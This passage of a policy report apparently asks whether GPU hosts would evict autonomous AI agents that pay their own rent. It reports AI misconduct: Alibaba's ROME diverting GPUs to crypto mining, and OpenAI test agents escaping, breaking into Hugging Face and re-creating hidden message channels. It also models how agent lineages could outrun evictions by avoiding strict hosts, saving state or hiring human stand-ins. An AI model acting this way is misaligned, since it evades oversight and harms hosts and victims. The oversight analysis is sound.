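It also had a person behind it, Ayrey, whom a worried host could have contacted. He considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, warns against assuming that an agent with a wallet is independent. Current agents can plan and make many decisions on their own, but whoever administers their servers can still shut them down.

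### Spore.fun, where the host was the sponsor

Spore.fun comes closer to agents paying their own rent. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched it on 25 December 2024. Phala rents out secure enclaves, sealed parts of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers twice for *Spore in the Wild*.

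Each agent launched its own meme coin and used the proceeds to pay rent to Phala. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with random changes to their settings. If it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut itself down and its remaining money went into a common fund.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, all of which were gone by 18 May 2025. The original still had a coin worth $1.1 million and a wallet balance of $114,072. If it could have converted that balance to dollars, it could have paid for nearly 600 days on the example's machine.

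The main threat to the descendants came from traders. Some used automated programs to buy up each new coin as soon as it appeared, which made the first launches fail. A developer told Hu and colleagues about a second shutdown rule, under which the server stopped running an agent whose coin lost value for two weeks. Neither rule depended on unpaid rent, so the project could shut down a tenant that still had money. A host that cared only about rent wouldn't do that, but Phala was running an experiment that also advertised its servers.

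Accounts differ on whether anyone could have stopped these agents. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the person who deploys such an agent can't terminate it alone. Their earlier case study mentions a kill switch that let the developers end any agent. The case study is more believable on this point because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system.

The social network X could also have cut off the agents, which relied on it to promote their coins. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually a meme coin, so a change in one platform's policy can ruin them. An agent like this may well lose its income before its host has a reason to look into it.

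Hu and Rong report no objection from the machines' owners. Phala's network can also use volunteers' computers. An enclave would have kept a volunteer from investigating what an agent was doing, but the volunteer could still have evicted the agent by switching the computer off.

### The automatons

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced what he called the first AI that earns its own existence. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's page, describes how the free program works. When it first starts, it creates a wallet and asks for a name, an opening instruction and its creator's address. It then works without supervision. As its credit falls, it switches to a cheaper AI model and drops nonessential tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero.

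The automaton's built-in rules forbid fraud, spam and breaking into other systems, and require it to accept shutdown rather than harm anyone. An automaton that followed them would be close to an ideal orderly tenant. It would also have a recorded creator who can read its logs and add to its funds, so it would become ownerless only if that person died or lost interest.

The automatons were meant to rent from Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to AI models for stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar). Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that it asks for no account or proof of identity, and that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at any real scale. Wen wrote on the project page that he had bought more servers for it, so he was effectively both host and sponsor.

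Wen was also paying at least some of the tenants' bills. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that thousands of automatons were running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards trying to keep up. The $1,000 comes to at most 50 cents per agent, and agents that covered their own costs wouldn't have needed it.

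Wen's count came from automatons checking the code-sharing site GitHub for updates, which shows that the programs were running but not that they were earning money. He was vague about which of them made money, saying that a successful agent wouldn't give away its method, but an agent with no income wouldn't disclose a method either. Blockworks' *Thursday links* put the balance of Wen's own automaton at 42.17 USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar. That would rent an RTX 4090 for about 45 hours at the May 2026 median price.

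The objection on record came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who wasn't hosting any of the automatons. He argued that agents which act for longer without human feedback are a step in the wrong direction. Another developer, Nader Dabit, replied that progress in cryptocurrency had usually come from people releasing strange things before anyone saw the point. Christopher wanted more such experiments, but in controlled settings. Nobody seems to have published what happened to the automatons after those first weeks.

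### Living on an allowance

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each with no further instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, Sami, was still running after five months and had looked for paid programming tasks, bid for jobs and written books to sell. The article relies on a single thread on X.

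*OpenLife* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, suggests that the agent was much less self-supporting. On about day 79, sami turned its essays into a short book. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money that any of the project's agents had earned outside the researchers' assignments. $600 over five months is about $4 a day, so the sale paid for little more than a day. Unless its income later grew a great deal, sami lasted because it spent slowly.

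An agent that has been left enough money needs no income and can pay a host as reliably as one that earns. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that carries out a dead person's wishes and spends no more than the return on its endowment. At a 4% return, about $200,000 would rent an RTX 4090 indefinitely at the May median price. The host would be paid on time even though the agent's owner was known to be dead. The project is speculative design and has activated no such agent.

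Researchers have also built software that buys its own servers and copies itself onto them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network that starts from one machine set up by a human. The tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, so no real host had to decide whether to keep the tenant.

### Agents that caused trouble

In May 2026 an agent ran up a $6,531 bill on Amazon's cloud while scanning a hobby computer network. The agent's operator noticed the problem before Amazon did. The same money would have rented the worked example's machine for 34 days. Heavy use looks like good business to the provider, so the customer paying for it has more reason to investigate.

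On a token-paid marketplace, the agent would have spent its deposit and stopped. Prepayment limits the damage, but it also removes the alarming bill that made this operator investigate. Nobody would be alarmed by a bill if the agent had no owner.

ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, diverted some of the GPUs it was running on to mining cryptocurrency, which triggered a firewall alert. Alibaba was losing its own computing time, so it had good reason to stop the mining. A GPU host doesn't have that reason, because a tenant that mines on a rented card has paid for the computing time. During the Pearl rush, the customers who filled Vast.ai's machines were miners.

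The alarm came from a standing firewall rule, so no one had to be suspicious first. The same was true of the blocks in Canali and colleagues' trial. But a firewall monitors network connections, so it wouldn't flag a tenant that ran a language model and connected only to ordinary websites.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Along the way they reached a system that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud company. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform wasn't compromised and that the customer had left the system open to anyone on the internet.

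Modal's tenant was a genuine customer with an ordinary account, and the agents were using a machine that customer had rented. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have revealed the agents. A GPU host could likewise have a respectable tenant whose machine an outside agent has taken over.

OpenAI's own machines provide the better evidence on detection. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents misused the company's test systems for weeks and left messages there for one another. Staff fixing a server outage unknowingly deleted the messages, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. The researchers discovered both channels only when they later analysed the agents' behaviour.

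OpenAI had full access to its own machines and knew it was testing agents for hacking ability. A host with four GPUs and a manifest to read has much less information. The agents also did things that left traces, such as attacking systems and storing stolen credentials, which an orderly agent wouldn't do.

### Companies that want agents as customers

Some compute companies advertise for AI agents as customers. Conway Cloud's slogan in 2026 was "infrastructure where the customer is AI". Phala presents Spore.fun as a customer success story and lists among its features the rule that unsuccessful agents destroy themselves. Phala's *User-Owned Agents Everywhere* (10 June 2025) called agents that protect privacy and operate on their own the next frontier for AI. A report Phala published the same year has a chapter titled "The End Game is Unruggable AI Agent". To "rug" investors is to disappear with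 their money, so an unruggable agent is one whose creator can't do that.

EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here*, an undated page from another cloud company, features an AI cartoonist called Sovra that "earns for its survival". Hu and Long add that Venice.ai sells answers from AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can buy answers there instead of renting a GPU.

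These announcements show what the companies hope to sell. Most of the buyers are probably people building agents. The companies don't say they want tenants with no owner, and the agents in Phala's 2025 post belong to users. But a company that sells freedom from interference would find it awkward to let hosts evict a tenant for having nobody in charge, because such a tenant is close to what the company advertises.

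### Why people build them

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents on blockchains and secure enclaves, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings, most of them from a 2025 conference on agents and Ethereum. The interviewees' main motive was trust. They expected a machine to cheat people less than a human would, and they liked that the agent held the keys to its wallet, because a creator without the keys can't sell off the agent's tokens and vanish.

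Some also valued an agent that would outlast its organisers. One pointed out that people come and go, while an agent can keep executing a policy without anyone getting up at 3 a.m. to approve a payment. On this view, having no person in charge is an advantage, and a host that evicts tenants on suspicion is a risk to design around.

Such an agent can also pay rent for longer if its backers don't mind losing money. One interviewee said that cryptocurrency users treat what they put into an agent as a token in a game and don't much mind losing it. An agent with enough of these backers could pay its host for months without doing useful work, until interest faded.

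One interviewee said their organisation hadn't launched the coin associated with an agent but did control whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". Hosts mostly have less legal liability than that, but the remark shows that someone who controls an agent's computing can feel responsible for it, and that feeling might lead a host to investigate.

A developer at a cloud provider said it is very hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and won't start again elsewhere. Another interviewee thought most current agents would fail if they lost their data feeds or access to outside services.

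Five of the 13 interviewees worked for companies that provide decentralised computing, so they had a commercial interest. Hu and colleagues recruited participants by contacting known developers and following up referrals, which tends to produce enthusiasts. The interviews show why people build these agents, but not how an ordinary host with a spare graphics card feels about them.

Qu and colleagues suggest two other motives. An agent that can move between platforms is a safer source of profit for its developer, because no single company can end that profit by closing an account. Other developers may release an agent as an open-ended experiment and not want to control it afterwards. These developers are the more likely source of ownerless agents.

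### What leaves a record

| Case | Who paid | Who could stop it | Why there is a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Unclear | Probably Ayrey | Fame and money |
| Spore.fun | The agents, from coin sales | Phala's team | Its developers gave researchers interviews and data |
| Automatons | Partly Wen | Wen, for those on his servers | Wen promoted them |
| OpenLife's sami | Mostly the research project | Presumably the project | The project published a paper |
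| Network-scanning agent | Its operator | Its operator | A large bill |
| ROME | Alibaba | Alibaba | A firewall alert |
| OpenAI's test agents | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI and the companies they reached | A break-in |

Each of these agents became known because somebody promoted or studied it, or because it caused trouble. An ownerless agent that behaves well has nobody to publicise it, and its host has no incident to report. Even a host that evicts such an agent may never learn that the tenant was one.

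Records are even less likely when an agent runs in an enclave, because the host can't see inside it. Hu and Rong point out in a later paper that responsibility for such an agent is spread among its designers, the infrastructure providers, the people who govern the network and those who trade with it, so nobody may be obliged to keep records about it.

The lack of reported evictions is only weak evidence that GPU hosts never evict ownerless agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosts have had 100 such agents as tenants and that one eviction in a hundred led to a published account. If hosts had evicted one in ten of the agents, the chance of finding no published account would be about 90%. If they had evicted half, it would still be about 61%.

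A lack of public complaints about eviction would be stronger evidence for an agent with a large following. Its fans and developers would have good reason to complain publicly if a host evicted it, as the Akash representative did when Hetzner shut down machines that supported Solana. If a few famous agents ran for years on independent hosts without such a complaint, that would be modest evidence that those hosts leave agents alone. But Spore.fun ran on its sponsor's network, Wen supplied the automatons' servers, and Truth Terminal's host is unknown.

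## What would change a host's decision

No recorded case shows a host evicting an ownerless agent that was paying its rent. One reason, according to the economic model, is that a host under knowledge-based liability can only lose money by investigating its tenants. Seven pressures could alter that calculation by changing the cost of evicting (D), the chance that a tenant is harmful (p), the expected loss from keeping a harmful one (H) or the cost of investigating (c). Most would make hosts quicker to remove tenants they already know are harmful, but only a repeated identity check would show whether anyone is still in charge of an agent.

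### Specific notice from a trusted body

A notice that names the tenant and describes the harm cuts c to almost nothing and raises p for that tenant close to certainty. It also gives the host the knowledge that most liability depends on. A blacklist publisher, a police force or a government AI institute could send such a notice.

In the web-hosting studies, detailed notices got more hacked sites cleaned up. A sender's good reputation added little unless the sender could also block the host's network, as Spamhaus can.

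If a notice is right nine times in ten, the host in the worked example evicts when H is above $1,067. A home host that could pay only $5,000 and has a 10% chance of losing in court has an H of $500, so it still keeps the tenant. The notice probably raises its chance of losing, though, because it proves that the host knew. Evicting the tenant becomes the more profitable choice once that chance reaches about 21%.

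It is unclear what a notice about an escaped AI should contain. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Having nobody in charge of a tenant is not in itself wrongdoing, so most hosts could lawfully ignore a notice that contained only that claim. Careful notices would do honest tenants little harm, but a trusted sender's mistakes would harm them more than a stranger's, because hosts are less likely to check a trusted sender's claims.

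### Eviction without a penalty

A marketplace can lower D by waiving its own penalties when a host evicts a tenant for suspected abuse. On TensorDock, dropping the 14 free days would cut the cost of reporting a crime from $3,648 to $960. Akash charges no fine, but it could let hosts cut short an agreed notice period in such cases. It could also add a fifth closing code, for abuse, which would show for the first time how often hosts evict for that reason.

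A lower D makes a host more willing to act on what it already knows, but gives it no reason to find out more. On TensorDock, under knowledge-based liability, investigating a tenant would cost the host $4.80 instead of $18, plus its time in both cases.

Hosts might also use the code to get out of their commitments when rental prices rise. A marketplace could remove most of that incentive by making the host relist the machine at the old price until the notice period would have ended.

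### Paying hosts for lost rent or for reports

Under knowledge-based liability, a payment of R for each harmful tenant that a host finds and evicts makes looking worthwhile when

$$p\,(R - D) > c$$

If R only replaces the lost rent, the left side is zero. The host no longer loses money by finding a harmful tenant, but it still has no financial reason to investigate. With D at $960, p at 0.5% and an hour's work at $50, R has to exceed $10,960 for investigating to be profitable. If an investigation detects only 30% of harmful tenants, R has to exceed about $34,300.

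A marketplace's community fund or a government could pay the rewards. Praetor's developers requested roughly $50,000 from Akash's fund, enough for four rewards at the lower figure.

Two members of the US Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese access to American chips. It would put a host that already suspected a tenant and wanted to report it on firmer legal ground, but it involves no money and would give other hosts no new reason to investigate.

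Rewards also encourage fraud. A host could open a second wallet, rent its own machine for a day, run something malicious on it and report the fake tenant. Most of the $192 in rent would come back to the host, and the reward would be 57 times the rent. A fund could protect itself by paying only when an outside victim confirms the harm, but it would then pay nothing to a host that caught an agent before it hurt anyone.

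### Checking who tenants are

A duty to identify customers adds a fixed amount to c for every tenant and penalises a host that fails to identify them, even if no one is harmed. It also lowers p by keeping out people who won't give their names. Most public proposals about compute providers involve this kind of duty.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, under two presidential orders, that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training AI models useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty depended on "knowledge", but according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, that included being aware that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from wilful blindness,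 so a host couldn't have avoided the duty by refusing to investigate.

Two months later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed a wider role for compute providers, who would secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers and, in some cases, enforce rules, for example by disabling an AI that behaved like a computer worm. Providers could do much of this with data they already collect, such as billing records and basic measurements of hardware use. But the plan concerned customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so it didn't apply to a host with four GPUs. Heim and colleagues also warned that the plan would work only if many countries joined, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

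i2Coalition, the trade body for internet infrastructure companies, filed nearly 40 pages of comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the coalition's members as small or medium-sized. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two orders behind it.

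The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only to very large data centres. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls the size threshold a key issue for comment. The threshold would have to be cut enormously for the rule to cover a host with four GPUs.

An identity check at sign-up wouldn't detect an agent whose owner later died or lost interest, so a marketplace would have to repeat the check. If every tenant had to produce a responsible person every 90 days, an agent that lost its owner would go unnoticed for 45 days on average. An agent with money might hire someone to pass the check, though that person might then be answerable for the agent. Qu and colleagues point to a website where agents can already hire people.

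Such a person would be useful because an agent's conduct can drift. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than the honest work it started with. Good alignment training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. An owner could notice the change and intervene, whereas a host would see much the same manifest and rent as before.

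Hosts can't afford much checking on small leases. Akash earned under $6 for each new lease in early 2026, so a $2 check on every lease would have taken about a third of the revenue. Checking each wallet once a quarter would cost less, because many tenants open several leases.

### Confiscating deposits

A marketplace could slash a host's deposit if the host kept a tenant after the tenant's wallet appeared on an official list. This raises H more reliably than a lawsuit can, because the marketplace already holds the money, so it doesn't matter whether the host could pay a judgment, and the blockchain shows whether the lease is still open. If detection is almost certain, the penalty only needs to exceed D, which is $960 in the basic example and $7,430 for a tenant that would have stayed another 90 days.

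Networks could slash a host's deposit for keeping a tenant whose wallet is on a blocklist. Aethir and io.net could already do this, since they slash deposits for hosts' own faults. Checking the list would take almost no effort, as with sanctions lists, but an agent can open a new wallet in seconds, and hosts would learn nothing about unlisted tenants. On Akash, the blockchain wouldn't let a host that had agreed to a notice period evict a listed tenant until the period ended, so the host would lose its deposit unless a listing ended the period automatically.

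Whoever keeps the list would have great power over tenants. Murty proposed letting each host edit its own copy, so a wrong entry would affect only the hosts that kept it. But if hosts had deposits at stake, a wrongly listed tenant could lose every host on the network within a day. No host would have reason to hear the tenant's side, because doubting the list would cost it money.

### Insurance and bonds

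A marketplace could require hosts to carry liability insurance, which would turn H into a regular premium and cover judgments that home hosts couldn't pay themselves. Under strict liability, the fair premium in the worked example is $500 per tenant. A check that caught 30% of harmful tenants would save the insurer up to $150 per tenant, so a premium discount could pay for up to three hours of checking at $50 an hour.

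Under knowledge-based liability, a host isn't liable for harm it doesn't know about. Hosts that never investigate are therefore the cheapest to insure, and insurers have no reason to offer a discount for investigating. Policies also commonly exclude harm that the customer knew about, so a host that found a problem and delayed acting could lose its cover.

Qu and colleagues would put the obligation on the agent. They suggest a limited legal status that would let courts fine an agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They would also let authorities freeze or seize its funds. To stop people from using agents to avoid liability, they would keep anyone who materially enables or benefits from an agent's deployment partly liable. A court might decide that this includes a host that knowingly accepts rent from an agent.

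A bond works even if the agent has no owner, because victims can claim from it no matter who launched the agent. The difficulty for honest tenants is raising the money. A funded start-up could easily put up a refundable $1,000, about 200 times Akash's minimum deposit, but many students couldn't.

### Pressure from an internet provider or data centre

The companies that connect a host to the internet can raise H by threatening to cut it off, and this pressure has worked best on unwilling hosts. CyberBunker's staff ignored almost every complaint but switched off a few servers when their own internet supplier might have blocked them.

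The average Akash host earned about $1,450 a month from ten leases in early 2026. Losing its connection for a week would cost it about $340 in rent. Evicting one average tenant and waiting five days for another would cost $24, so evicting saves money on average if keeping the tenant adds more than a 7% chance of a week's disconnection. The threat of disconnection works even on a host with no savings, unlike the threat of a lawsuit.

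An internet provider sees only traffic, however, so it has no reason to complain about an agent whose traffic causes no trouble. When a provider does act, it cuts off everyone on the connection. On the average Akash host, one tenant could cause nine others to lose their machines.

### Hosts in the plans for an escaped AI

Several groups have planned for an AI that escapes human control. Somani and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to governments, AI developers and researchers. They want governments to share more information and track computing resources, which would help someone find the host running the AI but would give the host no incentive to help.

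*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three levels of response to an AI that resists control. The lowest is closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle level includes "compute infrastructure denial", such as shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions. The highest is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the middle level assumes authorities can reach the infrastructure, and that a capable AI might have spread to consumer machines. The threat also returns if authorities relax these measures before they have eliminated the AI, so former hosts would have to keep refusing to run it long after the emergency.

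*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closest to asking hosts for help. It cites work by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on AI systems that copy themselves and run without control. Its emergency measures include tracing an AI through its internet address and requiring identity or proof-of-humanity checks at cloud companies, payment services and freelance websites. It also suggests publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with such systems. These campaigns would appeal to a host's conscience without changing its costs.

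Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be relatively simple, but might be impossible once the AI had spread to personal computers. They rate controls at data centres as technically ready. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack even a working prototype. Home GPUs fall into this second category.

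Two other RAND projects concern even larger emergencies. Vermeer (2025) considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach, which excludes local measures such as eviction. In *Infinite Potential*, participants in an exercise advised the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attributing the attack emerged as a key need. Hosts could help with attribution even if they had never investigated a tenant, because they hold wallet addresses, manifests and perhaps logs. They would be more willing to keep that evidence if the law barred its use in lawsuits against them.

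A well-behaved ownerless agent wouldn't trigger these plans. Gruetzemacher's framework covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but a host can stop an agent on a single machine with one command. A commenter on the forum question *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* points out that an AI that earned its money legitimately, through freelance work or an online business, would be much harder to detect.

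### When copies outrun evictions

All of these pressures work through individual hosts, so they may fail against an agent that survives as a line of copies. Qu and colleagues write the condition for the line's survival as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

A simple model shows how many hosts would have to act. Suppose each copy starts another every I weeks on average. It lasts Lₜ weeks on a tolerant host, where it eventually runs out of money or breaks, and Lₑ weeks on a host that evicts. If a share s of hosts evict and copies land on hosts at random, each copy produces on average

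$$G = \frac{s\,L_e + (1-s)\,L_t}{I}$$

new copies in its lifetime. The line can last indefinitely if G is above 1 and dies out if it is below. This is the same condition as Qu and colleagues', because the takedown rate is one divided by a copy's average life. The line therefore dies out when

$$s > \frac{L_t - I}{L_t - L_e}$$

The table shows what share of hosts must evict to end the line, assuming a life of 20 weeks on a tolerant host. The 20-week figure is invented.

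| Time between copies | Eviction after a day | Eviction after a week | Eviction after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 5 weeks | 76% | 79% | 94% |
| 2 weeks | 91% | 95% | Impossible |

The share of hosts that evict matters more than how quickly they do it. Evicting within a day instead of a week hardly changes the result, because the line survives at hosts that never evict. Speed decides the result only when eviction takes longer than copying, as in the bottom right cell, where the line survives even if every host evicts. A four-week eviction time may not be pessimistic, since 21 of the 22 web hosts in Canali and colleagues' trial gave their customers no warning in 25 days.

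Evicting a copy matters most when the line is small. If copying and failure happen at random but steady rates, a single copy that reproduces every ten weeks has a 50% chance of leaving no lasting line even if no host evicts it. Evicting it raises that chance to 100%. This costs the example's host $960, or $1,920 per expected extinction. With ten copies running, evicting one raises the chance that the line dies out from about 0.1% to 0.2%, which works out to about $980,000 per expected extinction. A host can't see how many copies exist, so it can't tell which case applies.

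The model's assumptions favor the hosts. Copies wouldn't stay randomly distributed across hosts for long, because an agent that learned which hosts evict could avoid them. An agent that saved its state elsewhere could also restart after an eviction.

Copying costs money, though. If the blogging agent, with $42 a week left after rent, gave each new copy four weeks' rent, it would need about 15 weeks to save for one. The line of copies would then die out if 26% of hosts evicted their copies within a week. If each copy also had to post a $1,000 bond, saving would take 39 weeks, longer than the average copy lasts, and the line would die out even without evictions. An agent earning $1,000 a week could save the same amount in two weeks, so a bond would stop only poorer agents.

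Qu and colleagues suggest measures of this sort, including costs for fully automated customers and monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server purchases. They don't expect such controls to eliminate these agents. They think central control affects "prevalence, not existence", and that even a few agents that are hard to shut down could do a lot of harm.

### What more policing would cost

Honest tenants who resemble an ownerless agent are most at risk of eviction. Suppose one tenant in 1,000 has no owner, and 1% of honest tenants miss each quarterly identity check because they are ill, travelling or have changed their email address. Each round would then remove about ten honest tenants for every ownerless agent. A reminder and a few weeks' grace would reduce that number but would also give an agent time to hire a stand-in.

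Identity checks create a privacy risk even for tenants who pass them. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) argues that compulsory checks build up the stores of personal data that identity thieves want. It opens with a theft, reported in November 2026, of data on about 1.2 million people from a company serving Belgian recycling centres. Copies of passports on hundreds of home hosts' computers would be much worse protected. The marketplace could check identities itself and tell the host only that a tenant had passed, though its own database would then be worth stealing.

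Some honest tenants, such as a journalist analysing leaked files, have good reason to stay anonymous even from the marketplace. Others have no documents that a foreign company would accept. An identity rule strict enough to catch ownerless agents would send both these people and the agents to lenient hosts.

A reward for evictions, or a duty to act on complaints, would also make it easier for competitors to get an agent evicted with false complaints. A translation business losing customers to an agent could report it for fraud. In Canali and colleagues' trial, three of the 19 hosts that received a complaint about a clean website suspended the account or removed content. At that rate, a deposit of about $190, forfeited if the complaint failed, would make a false complaint lose money on average for someone who stood to gain $1,000 from an eviction. But many real victims would be unwilling to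 put up $190, especially in cryptocurrency, to report an agent that had already cheated them.
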